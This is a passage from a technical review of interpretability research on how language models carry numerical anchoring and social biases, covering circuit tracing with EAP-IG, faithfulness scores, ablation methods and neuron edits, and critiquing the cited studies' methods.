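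Loos and Eberle also extended the exchange one token at a time. Much of the change came at a few positions, especially in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and the chat markup, including the last token before the answer. Because these tokens were the same in every training example, Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at such positions, and that the model then retrieves it when processing later tokens. However, models tuned with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on the cache.

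None of the twelve behaviours involved numerical anchors, but the method would suit them. If fine-tuning moved a model's estimates closer to the slot machine's 114, exchanging caches could show whether it had changed how the model processes the prompt or how it produces the estimate. Exchanging them token by token could also show whether the change occurs at the number itself or at the chat markup after it.

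## Tracing the circuit that carries an anchor to the answer

Exchanging activations can show that an anchor's influence passes through a certain layer or token position, but not which parts of the network pass it on to which others. To trace those connections, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components or connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is replaced. In the most direct study so far of the route an anchor takes, Owusu and colleagues looked for the circuit through which irrelevant numbers influence answers in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

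### A multiple-choice version of anchoring

Circuit tracing needs a single quantity to explain, such as the gap between two logits, and an open-ended estimate doesn't provide one. Owusu and colleagues therefore converted 100 questions to multiple choice, taking them from the Open Anchoring Quest, a collection of data from human anchoring studies. Each question had nine numerical options covering the range between a low and a high anchor. They shuffled the option letters and averaged the results so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for anchoring.

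The slot-machine sentence contained the anchor number. The X characters in the control prompt took up as many tokens as that number because the method compares two runs position by position.

The tuned Qwen model's estimates moved down after the low anchor and up after the high one on only 2% of questions when it had two options, but on 66% when it had nine. The table shows how far the average estimate moved with nine options, as a share of the distance between the smallest and largest option, and on how many of the 100 questions the estimate moved towards the anchor.

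| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Questions, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 98 / 87 |
| Llama tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 92 / 65 |
| Qwen base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 98 / 95 |
| Qwen tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 75 / 82 |

Both base models already anchor, so instruction tuning did not create the bias in these models. Tuning increased the average shift in Qwen, while in Llama it strengthened the pull of low anchors and weakened the pull of high ones. In both families, the tuned model followed the anchor on fewer questions than the base model. The circuits can therefore show how tuning changed an existing bias, but not how a new one arises.

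### Turning the bias into a logit difference

Owusu and colleagues used a logit difference (LD) as the quantity to explain. They defined it as the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that corresponds to the anchor.

Suppose the logit difference (LD) is 3.0 in the control run and 1.0 with the anchor. The model still favors the correct answer, but the anchor has removed two-thirds of that answer's lead. The LD can therefore detect anchoring that doesn't change the model's answer.

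Owusu and colleagues checked whether changes in the LD correlated with shifts in the average estimate. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, so the LD accounts for between about 3% and about 56% of the variation in the shifts. At the lower end, a circuit that explains the LD perfectly may explain little of how far the estimates move.

The multiple-choice format also lets the model favour the anchor without forming an estimate. One option corresponds to the number on the slot machine, so the model could choose it by simple matching, which an open-ended question doesn't allow because it has no list of options. If the anchor instead shifts an estimate, it should also make the neighbouring options more likely, which simple matching should not do. Testing for this could distinguish the two explanations.

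### Scoring every connection with one gradient

An exact search for the circuit would patch each connection in turn and record the change in the LD. Each component reads the residual stream, so it has a connection, or *edge*, from every earlier component. An attention head has three edges from each earlier component, one each for its queries, keys and values. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Qwen2.5-7B has about 936,000 and Llama-3.1-8B about 1.59 million. Patching all of Llama's edges one at a time on 100 questions would take 159 million runs for each anchor.

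Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats each patch as a small change and assumes that the LD responds to it in a straight line. The method then needs only a run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the LD (its slope with respect to each activation). For a component *u*, or *node*, the estimated effect of inserting its output from the anchored run into the control run is

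node score = (output of *u* after the anchor − output of *u* in the control) · gradient of the LD with respect to that output

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) in the control run and (1, 3) after the anchor, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The output changes by (−1, 2), so the score is −1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.0. By this estimate, the head accounts for half of the fall in the LD from 3.0 to 1.0.

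For an edge from *u* to a later component *v*, the change in output is the same, but the gradient is taken at the input of *v*:

edge score = (output of *u* after the anchor − output of *u* in the control) · gradient of the LD with respect to the input of *v*

This counts only the part of the effect that enters through *v*. Suppose two later components read the head's output, with gradients of (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.1) at their inputs. The edge scores are −1.4 and +0.4, which add up to the node score of −1.0. Edge scores always add up to the node score, because a node can affect the output only through its outgoing edges.

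It also explains why a search by nodes can miss a head whose edge scores cancel out. If the second edge had scored +1.4, the head's total would be zero and the search would drop the head, even though one edge passes on the anchor's influence and the other counteracts it.

The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching* reports that they were good for the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small but bad for the whole residual stream, where a patch is no longer a small change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), edge scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that make the method miss important components. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms, since a researcher can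 check a flagged component with a real patch but will never look at one the method has ruled out.

### Averaging the slope along the way

Attribution patching can miss an edge when the gradient happens to be zero at the point where the method measures it. Suppose a neuron's input *a* is 1 in the control run and 6 after the anchor. The neuron has no effect on the LD until *a* exceeds 2.5, and then lowers it by *a* − 2.5. The anchor's true effect through this neuron is −3.5, but attribution patching estimates zero because the slope at *a* = 1 is zero.

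Integrated gradients avoid this by measuring the slope at several points between the two runs and averaging:

score = change in activation · average gradient over *m* points between the two runs

With *m* = 5, the points are *a* = 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The slope is −1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, for an average of −0.6. Multiplying by the change of 5 gives −3.0, much closer to −3.5.

Hanna and colleagues combined this with edge scores to make EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method Owusu and colleagues used. EAP-IG blends the input vectors of the two prompts in five proportions, and the network computes everything else. For an anchor, the blends lie between the vectors of "114" and those of the X characters. These blends don't correspond to any real text, so the network may process them in unusual ways.

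On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching effects, always higher than that of plain edge attribution scores. On a subject-verb agreement task, circuits built from the plain scores failed completely until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because they left out a vital connection from the input to the first MLP block, which circuits built using integrated gradients included.

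### Testing whether the circuit is enough

The scores only nominate a circuit. To test it, the researcher ranks the edges by score, keeps the top few per cent and runs the control prompt again, but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the anchored run. *Faithfulness* is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (LD with circuit − LD after anchor) / (LD in control − LD after anchor)

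If the LD is 3.0 in the control run, 1.0 after the anchor and 2.6 after the anchor with the circuit's edges replaced, faithfulness is (2.6 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 0.8. The anchor lowers the LD by 0.4 instead of 2.0 when it can act only through edges outside the circuit. Because this test uses real replacements, errors in the gradient estimates can lead to a poor choice of edges but can't inflate the faithfulness score.

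Faithfulness depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, therefore computes it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and takes the area under the curve. Owusu and colleagues report the same kind of score, with faithfulness limited to values between 0 and 1. Across the four models and two anchors, EAP-IG scored between 0.915 and 0.971, while random sets of edges scored 0.25 to 0.33.

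These scores are weaker evidence about small circuits than they seem. Random edges recover nothing at most sizes but still score 0.25, because the curve has to reach 1 when the circuit is the whole network, and the method draws a straight line between the points at 50% and 100%. That interval covers half of the total area. A ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards would score about 0.925, which is within the range that Owusu and colleagues found.

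Faithfulness at a fixed circuit size is more informative. At 5% of the edges, it was between 0.89 and 1.07 in the two Qwen models and between 0.68 and 0.86 in the Llama base model. In the tuned Llama model, it was 0.41 for low anchors and 0.86 for high ones. Five per cent is about 47,000 edges in Qwen and 80,000 in Llama. Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, so a circuit of this size could involve every one of them. Hanna and colleagues aimed for much smaller circuits, with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 325 to 650.

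The true anchoring circuit may be smaller than this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with a slower search that tests edges by actually patching them. In four models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the slower search kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to do about as well. Even at a fifth of its present size, the Llama circuit would have about 16,000 edges.

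### Connections or components

Plain node methods scored only 0.361 to 0.671 on anchoring, which is why Owusu and colleagues describe it in terms of pathways.

Edges have a clear advantage over nodes, but it may have little to do with anchoring. Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits were from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes. With integrated gradients used for both, edge circuits came closer than node circuits in all eleven combinations of model and task they tested, including arithmetic and picking the right name to complete a sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the average distance was 0.00 for edges and 0.18 for nodes.

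Part of the reason is how the benchmark measures circuit size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and a head in Llama has about 1,500 of these on average. A 5% budget therefore allows either 80,000 individually chosen edges or all the edges of about 53 typical heads, most of which may be irrelevant. Mueller and colleagues point out that node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. So despite this result, a handful of heads could still produce most of the anchor's effect, as a handful does for the cues that Gupta and colleagues studied. Testing this would require patching the best few heads together and measuring how much of the anchor's effect disappears.

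Edges between two attention heads make up 95% to 96% of all edges in the network but only 68% to 80% of the top 5%. Edges between heads and MLP blocks are four to seven times as common in the circuit as in the whole network, while edges between two MLP blocks stay below 1%. This pattern suggests that MLP blocks process the anchor number between steps in which attention heads move it, but it doesn't show what the MLP blocks compute.

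### Early in Llama, later in Qwen

Owusu and colleagues added up the absolute scores of all edges that start in each layer to see how deep in the network the circuit lies. Llama's pathways were early, with totals falling sharply after the middle layers, while Qwen's were later. Tuning did not change this pattern, and within each model the layer totals for low and high anchors were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.99.

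This way of counting favours early layers. A head in Llama's first layer has 3,009 outgoing edges, compared with two for a head in its last layer. If every edge had the same score, about three-quarters of the total would come from the first half of the network. Llama's profile may therefore partly reflect how many edges each layer has rather than the path of the anchor. The same imbalance applies to Qwen, so it is less likely to explain the difference between the families.

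The Llama result agrees with Huang and colleagues' causal tracing, but it can't show whether the early change is in the estimate itself or only in how the model reads the number. The method treats each component as a single node for the whole prompt, so an edge between two heads looks the same whether it acts at the anchor's position or at the last token. With only two model families tested, it is also unclear which profile is more typical of language models.

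### Low and high anchors

Within each model, the top 5% of edges for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share 5%. A circuit found with one type of anchor also worked well for the other. Its area score was within about 0.04 of the score for the circuit found with that other type. With 5% of the edges, its average faithfulness was 0.99 in the Qwen base model and 0.72 to 0.78 in the other three models. With 1% of the edges, average faithfulness fell to between 0.03 and 0.37.

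Owusu and colleagues infer that both kinds of anchor use a shared pathway, so a remedy might not have to treat them separately. This is reasonable for the effect as they measured it, but in both cases they compared a number with X characters. Some of the shared edges may therefore just recognise digits or match them to an option, without carrying the anchor's size. Comparing the low prompt with the high one would exclude those edges.

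### Circuits from before tuning in models after it

The circuits for the base and tuned versions of a model share 64% to 66% of their top edges, slightly less than the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits share within one version. The corresponding Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was 0.47 to 0.49.

Overlap alone doesn't show whether the circuits are interchangeable. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category (e.g. diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the effect on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Owusu and colleagues therefore tested each circuit in the other version of the model. The table gives faithfulness at 5% of the edges. Values above 1 mean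 that the model favoured the correct option more than in the control run.

| Tested on | Ranking from same model and anchor | Same model, other anchor | Other version, same anchor | Other version, other anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 | 0.777 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 | 1.044 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 | 0.667 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 | 0.540 |
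| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 | 0.442 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 | 1.038 |
| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 | 0.568 |

The sharpest drop is in the first row, for the Qwen base model on low anchors, where the model's own circuit recovered 0.917 of the effect and the tuned model's circuit recovered 0.291. The area score fell only from 0.971 to 0.910, because the tuned model's ranking recovers nearly as much of the effect once the circuit includes more edges. Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning preserves the broader pathway but changes which connections matter most.

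The rest of the table complicates this conclusion. The tuned Qwen model's high-anchor circuit recovered 0.777 of the base model's low-anchor effect and all of its high-anchor effect, but if tuning had changed Qwen's connections, every circuit from the tuned model should do badly in the base model. The tuned model's low-anchor circuit is the weak one, and it also recovered only 0.461 of the high-anchor effect in the tuned model itself. Llama's tuned low-anchor circuit likewise did about as poorly in both models, recovering 0.405 in the base model and 0.408 in the tuned model. In both cases, a poor ranking explains the failure at least as well as a change in the network does.

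Low-anchor rankings may be poor because low anchors have less effect on the LD. Faithfulness divides by the gap in LD between the control and anchored runs, so when that gap is small, small errors produce large ratios. Values such as 1.743 and 1.863 for the tuned Qwen model suggest this may be happening. With the example figures of 3.0 and 1.0, a faithfulness of 1.863 would correspond to an LD of about 4.7.

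The better evidence for a real change comes from testing the base Llama model's circuits in the tuned model. The two base circuits recovered between 0.166 and 0.571 of the tuned model's effects, while the tuned model's own high-anchor circuit recovered 0.807 and 0.864. That tuned circuit also recovered 0.667 and 1.000 of the effects in the base model. We would expect this pattern if the tuned model relies on the old connections plus some others. Qwen shows no such asymmetry, since its base model's circuits recovered 0.875 or more of the effects in its tuned model. Whether tuning changes the anchoring circuit may therefore depend on the model, but two families are too few to show what it depends on.

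The study also lacks a baseline for how much circuits differ when nothing has changed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same distribution. Settings can matter even more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing how the method combined scores and which replacement values it used lowered the Jaccard index to 0.086 for a tuned Llama model on a number-comparison task. Owusu and colleagues held the method fixed, but they used one set of 100 questions. Splitting the questions in half and ranking the edges on each half would show how much a model's circuit varies with the questions. If the circuits from the two halves also shared only about 65% of their edges, the overlap between base and tuned models would not be evidence of change.

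### New connections or new strengths

Fine-tuning can change how much each edge in a transformer carries, but it can't add edges, because every component already connects to all later ones. When researchers keep only the top 5% of ranked edges, a small change in strength can move an edge into or out of the circuit. "Different connections" may therefore mean that the model uses a new route, or only that it relies slightly more on some of its thousands of old routes and slightly less on others.

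Other comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning mostly support the second possibility, at least when the base model could already do the task. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects in boxes persisted after fine-tuning and kept its function, with some components added. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the ten early heads that most strongly carried a user's stated opinion had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model. Post-training had amplified this part of an existing mechanism but hardly changed the heads that retrieve the answer.

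Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, describe a larger change. They fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the base models performed badly on, and traced circuits with 5% of the edges at each stage of training. They found that edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, and concluded that fine-tuning works mainly by changing edges. But the ratio alone is weak evidence of rewiring, because a node normally stays in such a circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges will change faster than nodes under almost any disturbance.

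The closest parallel to anchoring is a study of false statements in the prompt, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Base models followed a brief false statement 65% to 87% of the time, and tuned models 22% to 37%. Despite this difference, the two versions largely relied on the same attention heads, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82, and these heads stayed in the upper half of the network. Their top 50 edges overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61.

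Pandere and colleagues decided beforehand to count an overlap above 0.6 as preserved and one below 0.3 as rewired. The overlap for anchoring, 0.47 to 0.49, falls between these thresholds, so it counts as neither. The comparison is loose, though, because Pandere's group looked at 50 edges and Owusu and colleagues looked at tens of thousands.

The two groups draw opposite practical lessons. Pandere and colleagues expect tools developed on a base model, such as probes or steering of particular heads, to carry over directly to the tuned one. Owusu and colleagues advise rechecking any intervention after post-training. The groups disagree partly because they examined different things. Pandere and colleagues strengthened and suppressed heads in both versions, and the answers shifted in the predicted direction all 36 times. They did not test whether a sparse set of edges from one version works in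 the other, a test the anchoring circuits sometimes failed. A tool that acts on whole heads may well keep working after tuning even if one that depends on exact connections fails, but nobody has yet tried a whole-head tool on anchoring.

### Testing whether a change in routing changes the bias

Showing that even a reliable difference between two circuits causes the difference in anchoring would require transferring the changed part and checking whether the bias follows. Gupta and colleagues did this in October for a user's suggested answer, using checkpoints from two consecutive late stages of post-training, the first on preferences between answers and the second by reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check. Across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of the suggested answer in 12 of 13 tests.

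In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each earlier token) in six middle layers, keeping the checkpoint's own weights for everything else. This moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions. Changing the attention patterns in these layers was therefore enough to produce most of the change in the bias.

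Other sets of layers can move the effect just as far. In Tulu, random sets of six layers did so when they included layer 17, which contains a head important for writing the cued answer. When the researchers excluded layer 17 and the other layers known to matter, all 20 random sets in each model moved the effect by less than 30%.

The same experiment would also work for anchoring. If tuning strengthened the effect of low anchors in Qwen by changing which tokens the heads attend to, giving the tuned model the base model's attention patterns should reduce its shift from 14.1% toward the base model's 11.2%.

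## Deleting or editing the parts blamed for a bias

If a bias is located in some part of a network, removing or rewriting that part should remove the bias and little else. A large enough deletion will remove almost any bias, because a broken model no longer has consistent preferences. A deletion is therefore convincing evidence of the bias's location only if it reduces the bias more than an equally large deletion elsewhere and leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

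### What goes in place of a deleted part

Researchers call the deletion of a part *ablation*. It never leaves an empty space, because later layers still read the residual stream, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for the part's output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the part's average output over a set of prompts.
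- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the part's output on a different prompt.

Zero ablation also removes whatever the part outputs on every prompt, which later layers may rely on. The other two methods keep this constant output and remove only what varies between prompts.

The measured effect of ablating a head can depend on what replaces its output. In the toy model, the head in layer 2 sets *h* to +1 after a high anchor, and the answer is 8 kg. Setting *h* to zero gives 6 kg, and so does replacing it with its average over equal numbers of high-anchor and low-anchor prompts. But if every prompt in the averaging set has a high anchor, the average is +1 and the ablation changes nothing. Resampling *h* from a low-anchor prompt gives 4 kg. The same head therefore seems to shift the estimate by 2 kg, 0 kg or 4 kg, depending on the replacement.

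Setting the flag to zero can also distort the output. Suppose the network stored the flag as 11, 9 or 10 instead of +1, −1 or 0, and layer 3 subtracted the 10 before using it. Replacing the flag with its average over both kinds of anchor would still give 6 kg, but zero ablation would give 6 + 2 × (0 − 10), or −14 kg.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take a pair of prompts that differ in one respect and find the midpoint between the part's two outputs:

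dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (output on the partner prompt − normal output)

The normal output has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's output −1. For a high anchor paired with a low one, the dose in the toy model is the new value of *h*. Two studies that ablate the same head by different methods may apply quite different doses.

### Compensation after a deletion

Ablation can also understate a part's role because other parts seem to make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for many individual heads in later layers.

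Ahmad and colleagues propose that the "backup" parts were already working against the main part, rather than switching on when it fails. Suppose layer 4 of the toy model, which so far has done nothing, subtracts 0.5*h* from the estimate. After a high anchor, layer 3 adds 2 kg and layer 4 subtracts 0.5 kg, for an answer of 7.5 kg. Ablating the head sets *h* to zero, and the answer falls to 6 kg. The bias has dropped by only 1.5 kg, although layer 3 was adding 2 kg. Layer 4's contribution has risen from −0.5 kg to 0, which looks like compensation, but the layer is still following the same rule.

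A series of doses can distinguish the two explanations where a single deletion can't, because a backup should switch on abruptly, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four instruction-tuned models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 directions that these neurons could influence, 52 worked against them and 16 with them. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses fairly well. However, the researchers had picked the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so backups may exist among the parts they didn't test.

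### GPT-2's preference for option A

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, made an early attempt to edit a bias out of a model. They studied the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and are small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, these models often pick A regardless of the content. In tests where A was never the right answer, GPT-2 Large chose it at least 97% of the time and GPT-2 Small 32% to 63% of the time. Li and Gao call this "anchored bias", but it is a preference for the first option, which is different from the numerical anchoring discussed in this report.

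They searched for its source with the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into logits as if it were the final one, to show which tokens it favours:

logits for a vector = output matrix × normalised vector

The lens also works on single neurons. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed *value vector* and an activity that depends on the prompt. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activity. Li and Gao looked for neurons whose contributions favoured "A" over the correct letter and found a few in the later layers of each model.

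One of these vectors in GPT-2 Large promotes "A" and "An", and one in GPT-2 Medium promotes "a", "an" and "another". Neurons like these probably help to predict articles in ordinary text, and the preference for option A may be a side effect. However, the lens shows only what a neuron contributes directly to the output, so it would miss a neuron that promoted A by influencing later layers.

Li and Gao then rewrote the vectors one at a time:

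new value vector = old value vector − output vector for "A" + 8 × output vector for the correct letter

After the edit, accuracy was often close to 100%. GPT-2 Small answered every question right in a five-option common-sense test. But removing a preference for A can't give a model knowledge it lacks. With two worked examples in the prompt instead of the edit, the four models averaged only 33% to 47% across the datasets. Most likely, the edit supplied the right letter for each question, as the formula implies. If so, the result shows that the vector can control the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the bias the vector carried.

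The test questions have the same problem. Li and Gao used only questions on which the model had wrongly chosen A, so an edited model that could never choose A would lose no points. In the two-option set, where B was always right, a model that always answered B would score 100%. A better test would subtract the vector for "A" without adding anything and include questions where A is correct.

To look for side effects, Li and Gao gave the edited models two tasks in their original format, without answer options. The models completed a sentence with the right name 79% to 91% of the time, and completed a range of years with a later year 96% to 99% of the time. Li and Gao concluded that the edit did some harm but no serious damage. They didn't test ordinary text, where damage to neurons that predict articles would be most likely to show.

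### Demographic bias and damage to other tasks

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for connections instead of neurons. They gave GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and measured the probability of positive and negative continuations. They then used attribution patching to compare each prompt with one about a nationality that showed no bias, and ranked the connections by their effect on this measure.

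Their figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the bias sits in a few layers and a few edges. In Llama-2, the most important edges were in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers. To reduce the bias measure by 90%, they had to ablate the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The measure was the total probability of positive words among the ten likeliest continuations, so it would also fall if the damaged model stopped producing sensible adjectives. Without a comparison that ablates equally many random edges, the drop is weak evidence that the bias is located in the edges they removed.

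The set of important edges was also unstable. For demographic bias, adding "As expected," to the start of the prompt left almost no overlap between the old and new sets. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare's works changed the set too, although the bias stayed the same. Either the model can produce the same bias through different edges, or the ranking is too noisy to identify the right ones.

To test for damage, Chandna and colleagues took activations from an altered prompt and substituted them for the originals on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. The table shows the resulting changes in bias and in performance on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognising names.

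| Model | Prompt | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Plain | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | "As expected, …" | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | Plain | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | "As expected, …" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Plain | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | "As expected, …" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

The paper infers that edges involved in bias also serve other language tasks. This fits the results for GPT-2 Small, but one intervention in Llama-2 cut the bias by a third with practically no damage. In GPT-2 Large, the intervention increased the bias on one prompt and removed most of it on the other.

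Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, made the missing comparison with random edges. They studied the tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". Patching the top 1% of edges reduced this bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small, 15% in GPT-2 Large, 26% in Llama-2 7B and 36% in Llama-3 8B. Patching the same number of random edges reduced it by 2%, 6%, 6% and 10%, respectively. The top-ranked edges therefore matter more than others, but most of the bias remained after they were patched. The reductions were much smaller than expected from the attribution scores, in which the top 1% of edges accounted for at least 70% of the signal in Llama-2.

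Both kinds of patching also made the models worse at grammar judgements, common-sense completions and general text prediction. Prama and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias and general language ability share pathways. But if patching random edges also does damage, some of the harm comes from patching so many edges at once, regardless of which ones.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that this problem extends beyond bias. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, then compared how much a task suffered when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated another task's. For circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average. These circuits shared many MLP blocks. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks,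 but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Whole components may therefore be too coarse to delete without harming other tasks, and the right neurons to delete may change from prompt to prompt.

When Prama and colleagues also repeated the Shakespeare fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for positive statements about "us", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. GPT-2 Small kept 98% after fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias, while Chandna and colleagues found that the top edges can change when the bias doesn't. A change in the top edges is therefore a poor sign of how fine-tuning affected the behaviour behind a learned bias.

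### Reducing attention to the favoured answer

A less drastic option than deleting a part is to weaken it. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) did this in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, using questions that have no right answer. In one prompt, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The researchers measured bias by dividing the probability of the model's preferred answer by the probability of the other answer, so a ratio of 1 is neutral.

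Their method, ATLAS, has two steps:

1. Find the three layers in which the last token of the prompt pays the most attention to the preferred candidate.
2. In each of these layers, multiply that attention by a factor between 0.01 and 1, choosing the value that brings the ratio closest to 1.

ATLAS repeats this search for every prompt. To summarise the results, Adiga and colleagues averaged the following score over prompts:

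score = exp(1 − ratio)

A ratio of 1 scores 1, and a ratio of 2 scores 0.37. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, improved from 0.31 to 0.75 on questions about age. The average gain across datasets ranged from 0.13 for Llama-3 to 0.31 for GPT-J. The text remained fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it is, rose by less than 1% on average.

The method tunes the factor on the same ratio that it reports, so some improvement is guaranteed. The comparison between layers is more informative. In GPT-J, adjusting the layers with the most attention to the candidate reduced the bias more than adjusting random layers or those with less attention. Most of the selected layers were in the last third of the network, and Adiga and colleagues conclude that the bias is concentrated there.

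These layers may instead be where the model retrieves the name it is about to give as its answer. Reducing attention to a name should make that name less likely whether a stereotype or solid evidence led the model to prefer it. This explanation is consistent with one ATLAS result: selecting layers by attention to the preferred candidate alone worked better than selecting them by the *difference* in attention between the two candidates, even though the difference is closer to a measure of bias. Applying ATLAS to questions where the text makes the answer clear would help to test this explanation. If it lowered the probability of those answers just as much, the layers would not be specific to bias.

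The studies also locate bias at different depths. In Llama-2, Chandna and colleagues found it mainly in early layers, Prama and colleagues found it in layers 16 to 23, and Adiga and colleagues point to the last third. They measured different biases with different methods, so the results don't contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that social bias has one location in the network.

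### Stereotype neurons with little effect on stereotypes

D'Souza (2026) found in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* that neurons can look important for a bias but have almost no effect on it. D'Souza trained a probe to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones, such as one ending in "dirty" from one ending in "clean". Given attention head outputs, the probe was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama-3.2-1B. D'Souza then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probe's success. Removing about the top 5% of neurons reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

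Setting these neurons to zero barely changed the models' preferences. Bias was measured as the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the stereotypical version a higher probability, where 50% is neutral. It fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama-3.2-1B, removing about 2% and 7% of the excess over 50%, respectively. General language ability hardly changed either.

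D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. If many neurons contribute to a stereotype direction in the residual stream, deleting a few hundred leaves most of it in place, and later attention heads can retrieve the same information from the input again. This is plausible, since a probe on GPT-2 Small's word embeddings also reached 73%, before any layer had processed the text.

That figure also has a simpler possible explanation. The probe uses activations from the complete sentence, including "dirty" or "clean", so it may just be detecting such words. When the model chooses between them, neither is in its input yet. The neurons that help the probe identify a stereotypical sentence may therefore not be those that make the model more likely to produce one.

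This result is compatible with Li and Gao's success because the two studies selected and changed neurons differently. Li and Gao selected neurons for their direct effect on the letter "A", while D'Souza selected them for their usefulness to a probe. D'Souza then only deleted neurons, which can remove no more than what those neurons contribute. Li and Gao also added a strong push towards another answer, and an edit like this can introduce an effect that the neurons didn't originally have.

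### Whether tracing shows where to edit

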